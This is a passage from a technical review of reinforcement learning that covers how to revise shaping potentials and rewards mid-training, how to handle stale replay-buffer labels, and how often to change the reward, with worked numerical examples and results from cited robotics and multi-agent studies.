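Potential-based shaping has a second interpretation, which Wiewiora worked out in 2003 for learners that keep a table of values. One learner receives the bonus and starts with all its estimates Q at zero. Another receives no bonus, but starts with each estimate equal to Φ(s). Give them the same experience, and the second learner's estimates will always equal Q(s, a) + Φ(s). To see why, take the error that the second learner corrects after a step in Q-learning:

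r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This rearranges to r + F + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a), the first learner's error. Both learners therefore make the same corrections, so a fixed potential has the same effect as an initial guess at the values.

Bahrpeyma adds that the two learners behave alike only if adding the same constant to the estimate for every action in a state does not affect how they choose actions. This is true of a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate, even if it occasionally picks at random. The equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, where correcting one estimate also changes others.

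### Revising the potential

An operator may want to change the potential once the robot's experience shows which places really are close to success. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to changing potentials in 2012. In their form, the bonus is

F = γΦ(new version, s′) − Φ(old version, s)

The old version applies when the learner leaves s, and the new version applies when it reaches s′. The new version then becomes the old version for the next step, so that step subtracts exactly what the learner received on arrival.

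An example shows what happens otherwise. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the learner moves from s₀ to s₁ and then to a terminal state. The potential is 1 at s₀ and 0 at the terminal state. The operator changes the potential of s₁ from 2 to 5 just as the learner arrives there.

| How the potential is applied | Bonus for s₀ to s₁ | Bonus for s₁ to the end | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 |
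| Revised, with versions paired | 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 3.5 − 4.5 = −1 |
| Revised, with one version within each step | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0.8 − 4.5 = −3.7 |

With correct pairing, the sum is −Φ(s₀), as it was before the revision. If each step instead uses a single version of the potential, 2 is added when the learner enters the state and 5 is subtracted when it leaves, so the residual is 0.9 × (2 − 5) = −2.7. Keddouri and colleagues derive the general result that a revision between steps t and t + 1 leaves a residual of γ^(t+1) × [old potential − new potential], with both potentials taken at the state the learner is in when the revision happens.

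This residual can change the best policy because it depends on the route. A second route, through a state whose potential did not change, would still total −1. If the route through s₁ is better on the task reward by less than 2.7, the residual makes it look worse. Lowering the potential from 5 to 2 would instead make the route through s₁ look 2.7 better than it is. One such trip among thousands has little effect, but a potential that changes at every step can leave a residual at every step.

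The simplest safeguard is to store the number used for the potential on arrival and subtract that same number on departure. It then doesn't matter whether the revision takes effect just before or just after the arrival bonus.

Fading out a bonus by multiplying all of it by a shrinking weight w can also change its discounted sum, because w[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] applies the same weight to both potentials in a step. If the operator keeps the potential of s₁ at 2 but halves the weight from 1 to 0.5 at s₁, the learner gets 0.8 and then −1, for a discounted sum of −0.1 instead of −1. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, in which the weight is part of the potential: γ × new weight × Φ(s′) − old weight × Φ(s).

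If the potential changes only between episodes, the problem doesn't arise. Each episode uses one version throughout, so its bonuses telescope to minus the starting potential, provided the terminal potential is zero. Keddouri and colleagues list the residual among the causes of their failed runs, but their weights changed between episodes, so the terms should cancel within each episode. The other causes they name, stale labels in the replay buffer and value estimates that lag behind the changes, more plausibly explain the collapse to 15.2%.

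### What the theorem leaves open

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the learner may not find it sooner, or at all. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Müller and Kudenko, notes that the speed of learning depends on the potential. Bahrpeyma describes its finding that adding a constant to the potential function can improve results with deep networks, although in the idealised theory this doesn't change which policy is best. He also cites work by Gupta and colleagues that found settings in which potential-based shaping seriously impaired performance.

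Revising the potential can mislead a learner even when the pairing is correct. Suppose that at s₁ the robot can take action A, worth 1.0 on the task reward, or action B, worth 0.5. Under the old potential of 2, their shaped values are −1.0 and −1.5. Under the new potential of 5, they are −4.0 and −4.5. After the revision, the robot tries A and lowers its estimate for A to −4.0. Its estimate for B is still −1.5, so B looks better until the robot has tried it often enough to correct that estimate.

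Wiewiora's algebra implies that if the operator subtracted 3 from both estimates at the moment of the revision, this would remove the new guidance along with the disturbance. In a table of values, revising the potential has the same effect as adding the change in Φ(s) to the estimates of a learner that receives no bonus. Subtracting the change returns those estimates to their earlier values. New guidance works by disturbing the estimates, so the team has to judge whether the disturbance will help.

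The theorem also assumes that the potential's version is part of the situation. A robot that observes only its position can't tell whether s₁ currently carries a potential of 2 or 5. If the potential follows a published schedule, adding the date to the robot's observations is enough. If it comes from the robot's own value estimates, a complete description of the situation would have to include them. Bahrpeyma cautions that a guarantee for this enlarged problem doesn't establish one for the original task. Correctly paired bonuses still cancel along any single path, regardless of what caused the revision, but the theorem doesn't show that a learner unable to observe the cause will settle on the best policy.

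The theorem also does not cover stored experience by itself. It applies to bonuses that the learner receives in order, each calculated from the versions in use at the time. A replay buffer mixes steps from many periods, and recomputing their bonuses creates a different problem from the one in the proof.

### Which revisions the guarantee covers

Bahrpeyma's four classes, which depend on how the revised signal relates to the task reward, separate methods that people often group together as reward shaping:

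| Class | What the learner receives | Example with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Additive shaping | The task reward plus a revised bonus | One point per parcel, plus a potential that the operator updates |
| Replacement | A revised reward instead of the task reward | A reward model for considerate driving, refitted during training |
| Redistribution or relabelling | The task reward, divided among steps or scored for another goal | The point for a parcel, spread over the turns that led to its delivery |
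| Adjacent guidance | The task reward unchanged | Advice that affects which turn the robot tries |

The guarantee covers only additive shaping, because the proof compares the task reward alone with the task reward plus a bonus that cancels. The theorem does not apply when a reward model replaces the task reward, because the learner then has no separate task reward to preserve. Redistribution changes when the learner receives credit, and relabelling can change which outcome earns it, so each would need its own proof. Bahrpeyma cites one such proof by Chan and colleagues, who show that their method for spreading a language model's score for a whole answer over its tokens is equivalent to potential-based shaping. The theorem also does not cover guidance that acts only on the choice of action, because such guidance adds no bonus to the reward.

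Making the guidance additive doesn't guarantee that the task stays the same, either. The bonus of 0.05 per forward step was additive, yet it led the robot to shuffle. Curiosity bonuses, which reward a learner for visiting unfamiliar states, can likewise make exploring more rewarding than finishing the task.

Some methods make other kinds of bonus safe by adding assumptions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduces a method that corrects bonuses using the learner's estimates. If an action seems worse than the current policy on the task reward, the correction limits its bonus so that the action still seems worse with the bonus included. This allows bonuses that depend on the learner's actions in ways that a potential can't express. The proof assumes that training ends in stable policies, and inaccurate estimates can make the correction wrong.

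In Bahrpeyma's comparison, no additive method both selects its guidance by measured performance and provably preserves the best policy, though he did not select the papers systematically. He considers the two properties compatible in principle. A team could combine them by using test results to set the potential while keeping the paired form of the bonus.

### The dispute over retrained potentials

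In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that any advice could be turned into a potential, without changing the best policy, by learning a value function for the advice and using it as Φ. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method can change the best policy, and that correcting it removed much of the benefit in their tests. They proposed instead to let advice influence the choice of action and gradually reduce that influence to zero.

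In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train simulated robot arms to do tasks such as opening a window. The task reward is 1 for each step in which the object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, compares pairs of camera images and judges which is closer to the goal. Every 4,000 steps, the researchers collect 20 more comparisons and retrain the potential. They keep it between 0 and 0.9, so that it stays below the goal reward, and set it to 0 at terminal states. After each retraining, they recompute the bonuses in the replay buffer. Citing Devlin and Kudenko, they write that the guarantee still holds as the potential changes, a claim that Bahrpeyma questions.

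Bahrpeyma sees two ways to read the recomputation. In one, the program updates the potential of the state the learner enters but keeps the old potential for the state it leaves. In the example above, this gives 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 for the first step and −2 for the second, for a discounted sum of 1.7. The correct sum is −1, so the stored trip is overvalued by 2.7 and the guarantee fails.

In the other reading, the program recomputes both potentials with the latest version. The stored trip then gives 3.5 and −5, and their discounted sum is again −1. If the retraining had also changed the potential of s₀ from 1 to 3, the sum would be −3 for every route from s₀. At any moment, therefore, the whole buffer describes a task with a fixed potential. The 1999 theorem covers that task, whereas the 2012 theorem covers a learner that receives its bonuses in order as the potential changes. After the next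 retraining, the learner faces another fixed-potential task with the same best policy but different values. Bahrpeyma concludes that neither reading establishes the claim as stated.

Müller and Kudenko's description favours the second reading. They write that they recompute the shaped rewards with the most recent version of the potential function, and nothing suggests that they keep an old potential for one of the two states in each step. Their pseudocode doesn't settle the matter. Each stored record contains two states, an action and a shaped reward, but the images needed to compute a potential go into a separate store, and the pseudocode doesn't show how the program finds the images for both states. If the program does update both potentials, the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged at every stage, but it is still unclear whether the learner converges. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge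 that frequent changes in the shaped rewards may hinder convergence.

Their experiments are encouraging on this point. In one test, they replaced the vision-language model with a labeller of known accuracy and, at each accuracy level, trained a robot arm 20 times to open a door. Even when every label was wrong, the learner eventually did better than one without guidance, although it tended to start more slowly. They suggest that the misleading bonuses may still have encouraged exploration. In other tests, with five runs per task, they compared their method with one that adds the learned score directly to the task reward. The direct method interfered with learning in three of five tasks. With the potential-based method, the robot learned faster than with the task reward alone in all five, as we would expect if the potential leaves the best policy unchanged. But we can't tell from the experiments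 how the program recomputes its bonuses. A small mismatch could also go unnoticed, because a robot that keeps the object in its goal position earns a point at every remaining step, while no single bonus can exceed 0.9.

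## What to do with experience scored under the old reward

After revising the reward, a team can keep the old reward labels in the replay buffer, recompute them, or stop using them. The best choice depends mostly on what the team stored and how much work it takes to produce a new label.

### How old and new labels blend

Suppose the buffer is full at 5,000 episodes, the size that Keddouri and colleagues used, and the learner samples from it uniformly. Each new episode pushes out the oldest one. When the robot has completed 1,000 episodes after a revision, 4,000 of the stored episodes still have stale labels, so on average they make up 80% of each batch. If the revision lowered the reward for some transition, or recorded step, from 1 to 0, the learner sees the label 1 four times as often as the label 0. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average label:

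0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The stale share reaches zero only after 5,000 new episodes. This calculation assumes the transition is equally common in old and new episodes. If the robot now makes that transition only a quarter as often, there are 250 fresh labels for every 4,000 stale ones, and the learned reward is 0.94.

Even a small share of stale labels can delay a change of policy. The robot rates the service road as the better route once it has learned a near-miss penalty of about 0.018, which is 18% of the true penalty of 0.1. With a full buffer of courtyard trips, this takes about 920 trips, even if the estimates always match the average of the stored labels, whereas it took eight trips without the buffer.

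Frequent revisions make the blend worse. If a team revises the reward every 1,000 episodes, at most 20% of this buffer is ever labelled under the current reward. The blend can also favour a route that no version of the reward ranked first. If one version scores three routes 1, 0 and 0.6, and the next scores them 0, 1 and 0.6, an equal blend scores them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which puts the third route first.

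The table compares the options 1,000 episodes after the revision, for the transition whose reward fell from 1 to 0:

| Choice | Episodes available | Stale share of a batch | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old labels | 5,000 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Recompute every label | 5,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Empty the buffer at the revision | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Keep only the latest 500 episodes | 500 | 0% | 0 |
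| Draw new episodes four times as often | 5,000 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Learn only from fresh data | The latest batch | 0% | 0 |

### Recomputing every label

Recomputing keeps all the experience and removes all the stale labels. The usual model for this is a procedure by Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, which trains simulated robots with a reward model fitted to preferences between short clips. It works as follows:

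1. The robot explores for 10,000 steps with no task reward, earning a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.
2. A teacher compares pairs of clips, and the program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
3. The program replaces the reward in every stored record with the new model's prediction.
4. The learner trains on the relabelled buffer while the robot gathers more experience. After 20,000 steps, or roughly 20 episodes, the procedure returns to the second step.

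The first relabelling changes the goal completely, because until then the rewards in the buffer are all exploration bonuses. Lee and colleagues tested each part's contribution on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. The teacher was a program that preferred the clip with the higher true reward. It made up to 1,400 comparisons, 70 at a time, so the reward was revised about 20 times. Over ten runs, relabelling worked considerably better than keeping the old labels. Adding the exploration phase made learning faster and improved the final result. They show these differences as learning curves and don't give scores.

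This is good evidence that stale labels do harm when the reward model changes every 20 episodes. But it comes from one task, and the test didn't include emptying or shrinking the buffer, so it doesn't show that recomputing is the best remedy.

Relabelling took little compute in this case. After 20 revisions the robot has taken about 400,000 steps, and rescoring them all means passing about 390 batches of 1,024 records through three small networks. This may explain why the practice has lasted. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train a traffic controller on a language model's preferences, relabelling every stored transition whenever the reward model changes. In *PRIMT*, which trains robots on the judgements of language and vision models, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PEBBLE as the base for every method they compared.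 All of those methods relabel, so the results can't show how much relabelling contributes.

Bahrpeyma questions whether any way of storing rewards is right in every respect. Keeping the original labels preserves what the learner received, but a batch then mixes rewards from several rules. Recomputing the rewards puts the whole buffer under one rule, but every target moves again at the next revision. If the revised part is a potential, both of its terms must come from the same version. He found no controlled study that isolates these trade-offs.

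Relabelling also spreads mistakes quickly. If the new reward model wrongly gives high scores to sudden braking, relabelling applies that error to all 5,000 episodes at once. A team that keeps the original labels can reverse the change.

How much outdated rewards matter depends on how much the reward model's predictions change between updates. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) measured this on two simulated walking tasks by calculating how much each stored transition's predicted reward varied across updates. They compared PEBBLE's reward model with their own version, REED, which also learns to predict the next state from all stored transitions, including those that no teacher has judged. REED's predicted rewards varied less when there were few preference labels, but there was little difference with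 500 or more.

Policies trained on the steadier rewards also performed better. With 50 labels, the four-legged robot earned 65% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward when using REED, compared with 38% for PEBBLE alone. Metcalf and colleagues think stability explains only part of the improvement, because new policies also learned better from REED's rewards after the researchers froze those rewards. REED isn't reliably better, though. The same version failed on two robot-arm tasks, where successive states looked too similar for it to learn anything from the prediction exercise.

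### Discarding, shrinking and reweighting

A team that can't recompute its labels can empty the buffer when it revises the reward. This removes the stale labels but also a lot of information that is still correct, such as how the robot handles on a wet ramp. Just after the reset, when the buffer holds only ten trips, the learner draws each one 500 times as often as it would from a full buffer, and a neural network can easily overfit to them. Rare events are especially hard to replace. If the robot tips over once in 1,000 trips, the full buffer has about five examples, while the new one may have none for a long time.

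Discarding old experience makes more sense if the environment changed along with the reward, since the recorded transitions would then be outdated as well as the rewards. Bahrpeyma suggests revising the reward only at the boundaries between training periods and emptying or reweighting the buffer there. The team would also refresh the target network at each boundary. He says this proposal still needs testing for each algorithm.

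Keeping the buffer small limits how long stale labels can last. If it holds 500 episodes, the stale labels are gone after 500 new ones. But the learner also has less varied experience, even when the reward hasn't changed for months. If the team knows when it revises the reward, it can keep a large buffer and empty it each time. A small buffer is more useful when changes are unannounced.

Another option is to keep the old episodes but draw the new ones more often. In the example, drawing each new episode four times as often as an old one still leaves half of each batch stale. Cutting the stale share to 5% would require drawing each new episode 76 times as often. The learner would be training almost entirely on the 1,000 new episodes, and the old ones would add little except a small bias.

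Some learners already weight their samples, and revising the reward can make this weighting harmful. A common rule draws a record more often when the learner's prediction error on it is larger. Suppose the estimate for the transition in the table has fallen to 0.2. A stale record labeled 1 then has an error of 0.8, while a fresh record labeled 0 has an error of 0.2. A learner that samples in proportion to error draws the stale record four times as often as the fresh one.

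*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes a weighting method for changing environments that improved performance by 11.5% over the best earlier replay methods on four simulated control tasks. However, the method selects experience to replay by measuring how a change affects the transitions between states. Revising the reward doesn't change those transitions, so this result is little help in deciding how to handle experience scored under the old reward.

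### Learning only from fresh data

An on-policy learner avoids stale reward labels, but it constantly needs new experience. This may be acceptable in a fast simulator but not for a robot that makes 40 deliveries a day.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with an on-policy version of Christiano and colleagues' method. On three movement tasks, the learner with the relabelled buffer needed 1,400 comparisons to match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The on-policy learner did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. The two learners also differed in other ways, including the exploration phase and the choice of clips to compare. Adding the exploration phase to the on-policy learner improved its performance on two of the three tasks.

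Later results are more mixed. Metcalf and colleagues report each learner's return as a percentage of the return of a policy trained on the true reward. In a button-pressing task with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE reached 66% and the on-policy learner 18%. In four-legged walking with 500 labels, PEBBLE reached 56% and the on-policy learner 80%. The benchmark policy may differ between the two algorithms, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a relabelled buffer may not always be better than fresh data.

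### What to store, and when new labels cost too much

The team can recompute a label only if the record contains everything the new reward depends on. If a record contains only the robot's position, its action and a score, nobody can work out how close the robot came to a pedestrian. The record needs the sensor readings, or at least features broad enough to compute rewards that the operator hasn't thought of yet. It should also include the version of the reward that produced the score. The team should store task rewards and bonuses in separate fields, before any rescaling, so that it can change one without recalculating the other.

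Likewise, for the robot's messages to customers, the team should store the customer's question, the full message and the judge's verdict on each criterion. If it then raises the penalty for impossible promises from two points to four, it can recalculate every total without using the judge again, but if it adds a criterion for politeness, the judge has to read the messages again.

Such repeated judging can take too long. A person who needs one minute to score a trip would take 83 hours to rescore 5,000 of them. A reward model saves time because people judge only a small sample and the model scores the rest. In one of the experiments by Lee and colleagues, a simulated walker had learned to hop on one leg under the benchmark's own reward. Human trainers taught it to use both legs with 200 comparisons, which took at most an hour. Wang and colleagues use large models as the judges and train a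 cheaper reward model on their preferences. The judges are still a significant expense. Switching to a smaller language model cut the cost by 94%, but performance fell by 16–26%.

If the new reward has to come directly from an expensive judge, the team can save money by rescoring fewer records. It can first rescore a random sample of perhaps 100 old trips to see whether the labels have changed enough to matter. It can rescore only the trips that the revision could affect, so a new courtyard penalty would not require rescoring the service-road records. It can also wait to rescore each record until the learner draws it, which avoids paying for records that leave the buffer unused. If even this costs too much, discarding the affected records is usually safer than training on scores the team knows are wrong.

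### What relabelling cannot repair

Relabelling immediately corrects the reward in each bootstrapped target, but the value estimate for the next state still reflects the old reward. In PEBBLE, the target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network at every second update, and γ is 0.99. If a revision raises every reward by the same amount, each refresh closes only 0.5% × 1% of the remaining gap to the new values, even if the current network fits its targets perfectly. Halving the gap therefore takes about 27,700 updates, which at one update per step is longer than the 20,000 steps between revisions. A uniform change is the slowest case, and differences between actions, which determine the policy, can settle much sooner.

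*Dual-Force* (2025) addresses this problem for a learner trained on a fixed dataset while its reward changes at every iteration. The learner's value and policy networks receive an encoding of the current reward as an extra input, so their outputs can change with the reward.

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, also keeps information from before the revision. PEBBLE uses Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With PEBBLE's settings, the influence of older gradients halves in about 7 updates in the first average and about 690 in the second. If a revision makes every gradient ten times larger, the first average adjusts much faster than the second, and within 20 updates the steps are about five times their normal size. If the gradients shrink instead, the steps can stay too small for thousands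 of updates. Resetting both averages takes very little compute, but a team has to do it separately from relabelling.

An experiment by Metcalf and colleagues gives some idea of the total harm these leftovers do. They froze the finished reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In four-legged walking with more than 200 labels, the new policy did better than the one trained while REED's reward model was still changing, as we would expect if relabelling leaves some damage behind. But on a two-legged walker the new policy usually did slightly worse, perhaps because the reward model had overfitted to the original policy's experience.

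Finally, relabelling can't add experience that the robot never had. If the robot took the service road on 1% of its trips, a buffer of 5,000 trips contains only 50 examples of the route that the new reward favours. If it never stopped to let pedestrians pass, the buffer contains no examples of waiting. The network can learn from correct labels that fast crossings are bad, but its estimate of the value of waiting is still a guess. A robot that is still driving can test that estimate by waiting, so it makes sense to increase exploration after a revision. When training is restricted to stored data, this test isn't possible, and Bahrpeyma warns that a higher predicted return may then reflect only the reward model's errors about unfamiliar behaviour.

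PEBBLE's exploration phase helps because it fills the buffer with varied behaviour before anyone has specified a goal. Wang and colleagues do something similar by having a language model write programs that carry out the task in various ways, then storing the resulting trajectories before training begins. Without these trajectories, their robot arm learned more slowly at first on two tasks but ended up performing about as well. They didn't test this after a change of reward, but an operator could do something similar then by driving the robot through a few dozen careful crossings and adding them to the buffer.

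## How often to revise the reward and how abruptly

Relabelling makes each revision less disruptive, but a team still has to decide how long to keep each version of the reward and how abruptly to replace it. The robot's operator could revise the reward between training runs. Within a single run, the operator could keep the reward fixed for a set number of trips, called a phase, and revise it only between phases. A smoother alternative is to move the reward slightly towards its new form after every trip. The operator could also apply each change immediately, however often changes come.

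Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved. Few experiments compare these options directly. The most useful so far is by Keddouri and colleagues, who compared the three options that work within a run.

### Three ways to revise within a run

In their experiment, a small language model reads an operator's instruction and returns five weights, each between 0 and 5. In the landmark task, the weights set how much the shaping reward values closeness to a landmark, coverage of all the landmarks, avoiding collisions, spreading out and speed. The potential is the weighted sum of five scores for the current state:

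Φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₅φ₅(s)

The model returns weights in about 200 milliseconds, so the program can request new ones before every episode. The weights can change because the operator's instruction changes at scheduled points in the run, or because the model samples its output at random and may return different weights for the same instruction.

One group of agents got no shaping reward. A second group got the model's latest weights in every episode. For a third, the weights changed only between phases. For the fourth, Keddouri and colleagues smoothed the weights after every episode:

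new weight = α × model's latest weight + (1 − α) × old weight

With α = 0.2, if a weight is 1 and the model asks for 5, the weight moves to 1.8, then 2.44, then 2.95.

They used three tasks. In Simple Spread, three agents have 25 steps to cover three landmarks. In Level-Based Foraging, three agents on a grid can collect food only if enough of them load it at the same moment. In SMAC 3m, three soldiers fight three opponents in a simplified version of the game StarCraft II. The learning algorithm was QMIX, which estimates a value for each agent and combines these through a mixing network into one value for the team. Each run lasted 100,000 episodes, and each condition had five runs with different random seeds. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, with the standard deviation across seeds:

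| Schedule | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | SMAC 3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| Revised every episode | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Fixed within phases | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

The failure in Simple Spread was consistent across seeds, with all five runs ending between 11.7% and 18.0%. The difference between phases and smoothing could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). In the foraging task, agents almost never succeeded without shaping, but they solved it equally well under all three schedules. The combat task left little room for improvement, though revising the reward every episode made the results less consistent.

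Keddouri and colleagues suggest that the danger depends on how well the learner does without shaping. If it can't learn the task at all, even an erratic bonus helps, but if it is already fairly competent, the disruption outweighs the help. They present this as a hypothesis, because they tested only one task of each kind and the tasks also differ in how often rewards arrive, how long episodes last and how the agents have to cooperate.

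The comparison also lacks a group whose shaping weights never changed. Phases and smoothing beat no shaping in Simple Spread, but a single well-chosen set of weights might have done just as well, so we can't tell whether the revisions helped. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They haven't tested intervals between the extremes, such as a revision every 1,000 or 5,000 episodes, or buffers of different sizes. They also don't report how many phases they used or how long each lasted, so we can't infer a safe interval from their results.

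### What caused the collapse

Keddouri and colleagues blame a combination of bonuses that no longer cancel, stale labels in the replay buffer, and value estimates that adapt too slowly, but they say they haven't measured how much each contributes. Their published settings allow some checks. The rest of this discussion is inferred from those settings, and they did not test it.

The bonuses should still cancel, because the weights change only between episodes. Stale labels are a more plausible cause, but they may do less harm here than expected. If half the stored copies of every step carry bonuses from one set of weights and half from another, the average bonus equals the bonus from the average weights, because the potential is a weighted sum. That bonus also cancels. A bias arises only if some steps have more recent labels than others, which will happen as the agents' behaviour changes. But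 the bonuses are only about a twentieth the size of the task reward, so this bias alone seems unlikely to explain the drop from 74% to 15%.

Results with a second algorithm, VDN, support this. VDN adds up the agents' values instead of passing them through a mixing network. Keddouri and colleagues kept everything else the same, including the buffer, so VDN had to learn from labels that were just as stale. Yet its success rate in Simple Spread was 81.6% with smoothing, 80.0% without shaping and 75.2% with revisions every episode. That last drop was about 5 points, compared with 59 for QMIX, and was well within the variation between seeds. Something about QMIX, perhaps its mixing network, must have made the disruption much worse. VDN also succeeded in 49.6% of foraging episodes without any shaping, compared with 0.1% for QMIX. A task that is hopeless for one algorithm may therefore be manageable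 for another, so a team can't judge the danger of revising the reward from the task alone.

Smoothing can't have worked by keeping stale labels out of the buffer. With α = 0.2, the old weights' share of the current weights after n episodes is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 21 episodes. The buffer holds 5,000 episodes, so 21 episodes after the operator gives a new instruction, almost every stored label is out of date, just as it would be after a sudden switch.

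Smoothing may have helped mainly by averaging out the language model's inconsistency. If its answers to one instruction vary independently around an average, smoothing multiplies their variance by α/(2 − α), which is one ninth when α = 0.2. Holding the weights fixed in phases has a similar effect, because the agents then experience only one answer per phase. If this is why smoothing helped, it would be simpler for the program to ask once per instruction and keep the answer, or to average nine answers, which takes less than two seconds and introduces no lag.

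There are two reasons to doubt this explanation, however. Keddouri and colleagues set the model to vary its answers very little, and they don't report how much the weights actually moved. Their preliminary test of α doesn't fit it well either. They trained one run in Simple Spread for each of six values. The second and third columns below follow from the smoothing formula:

| α | Episodes until a revision is 99% in force | Noise variance remaining | Best success | Final success |
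|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 1/199 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 1/39 | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 1/19 | 63.5% | 42.0% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 1/9 | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | 13 | about 1/6 | 85.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1/3 | 85.0% | 85.0% |

α = 0.1 finished 43 points below α = 0.5, though it should have done better if noise were the whole problem. Each value had only one run, so this gap may be chance, and the results vary too much to show a trend. The table is therefore a poor basis for choosing α. It does show how far a run can fall after its peak, which matters because the main results above come from each run's best checkpoint. A team that has to use the final policy may get a worse one.

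A further test suggests that keeping the reward fixed isn't always enough. For each of three new instructions, Keddouri and colleagues took a trained team that succeeded 80% of the time, set the reward weights to match the instruction, and trained for another 5,000 episodes without changing the weights again. Success fell to 0% for the instructions to rush to the landmarks and to coordinate as a team, and to 0.5% for the instruction to avoid collisions.

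They conclude that respecifying the reward late in training destabilises the learner, and that operators should override a trained policy rather than retrain it. Three runs from the same checkpoint are weak evidence for such broad conclusions. No run continued under the old reward weights, so restarting training might itself have caused the instability, for example by starting with an empty replay buffer. The runs may also have been too short. If the target network was still refreshed every 200 episodes, it was refreshed only 25 times in 5,000 episodes. A correction moves back about one step per refresh, so in a 25-step task the value estimates for the first steps would only just have started to reflect the new reward weights when training stopped.

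A change in the best policy can't explain the agents' behavior either, because shaping with a fixed potential leaves that policy unchanged. The best policy was still to cover the landmarks. An operator who wants to shift a team from speed to safety therefore has to change the task reward, not just the shaping weights.

### Revising between runs

A team that revises the reward only between runs avoids most of these problems, because each learner trains under a single reward. Language models made this approach popular. In 2023, researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere introduced Eureka, in which a language model reads a description of a robot's task and the simulator's code, then writes code for several reward functions. Eureka trains a new policy from scratch with each function, then gives the model the best one and its results so that it can write a new set. Text2Reward, from the same year, also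 has a language model write reward code, and refines it using people's feedback.

To avoid starting from scratch each time, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, asked how much of the old policy to keep when the reward changes. They mixed the weights of the best network so far with random ones:

starting network = share kept × old network + (1 − share kept) × random network

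A share of 1 keeps everything the robot has learned, and a share of 0 starts again. Random weights can help because long training may leave a network less able to learn something new. They used five rounds of revision with six candidate rewards in each, and scored the policies on the task's own measure of success, where higher is better:

| Share of old network kept | Ant (four-legged robot) | Humanoid | ShadowHand (robot hand) |
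|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.25 ± 1.31 | 7.24 ± 0.64 | 9.56 ± 2.17 |
| Half | 11.00 ± 0.71 | 8.13 ± 1.47 | 15.90 ± 2.25 |
| All | 11.06 ± 1.13 | 6.24 ± 3.76 | 21.58 ± 5.10 |
| Chosen by search | 12.07 ± 0.60 | 9.10 ± 1.06 | 24.34 ± 2.84 |

Keeping the whole network more than doubled the score for the robot hand, but for the humanoid it gave the lowest average and by far the most variable results. In the last row, the program briefly tested several shares for each new reward and continued with the most promising one. This procedure did best on all three tasks and needed 89% as much training data as Eureka. The figures in the first row are identical to those Huang and colleagues report for Eureka, which also chooses its candidate rewards differently, so some of the improvement may come from that difference rather than from keeping part of the network. Huang and colleagues used an on-policy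 learner, so it had no stale labels to deal with.

Even when each policy has plenty of time to learn, a revision can make things worse. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, compared a language model with a human expert at adjusting the reward for a racing game. The aim was to complete laps quickly without leaving the track. In each round, the model or the expert set four weights, which covered speed, leaving the road, position across the road and staying on course. An agent then trained to convergence and attempted 50 laps with each of five seeds. Both the model and the expert saw only a written summary of earlier weights and results, with no video. The table gives percentages of attempted laps:

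| Round | Model: completed | Model: off road | Model: timed out | Expert: completed | Expert: off road | Expert: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 | 83.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 13.6 | 83.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 32.0 | 6.0 | 66.0 | 29.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 86.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 52.0 |

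The language model improved quickly after its first feedback and then made small adjustments. The expert made larger changes, started more slowly and reached a higher peak. The cars were about equally fast, averaging 855 steps per lap in the model's last round and 850 in the expert's best.

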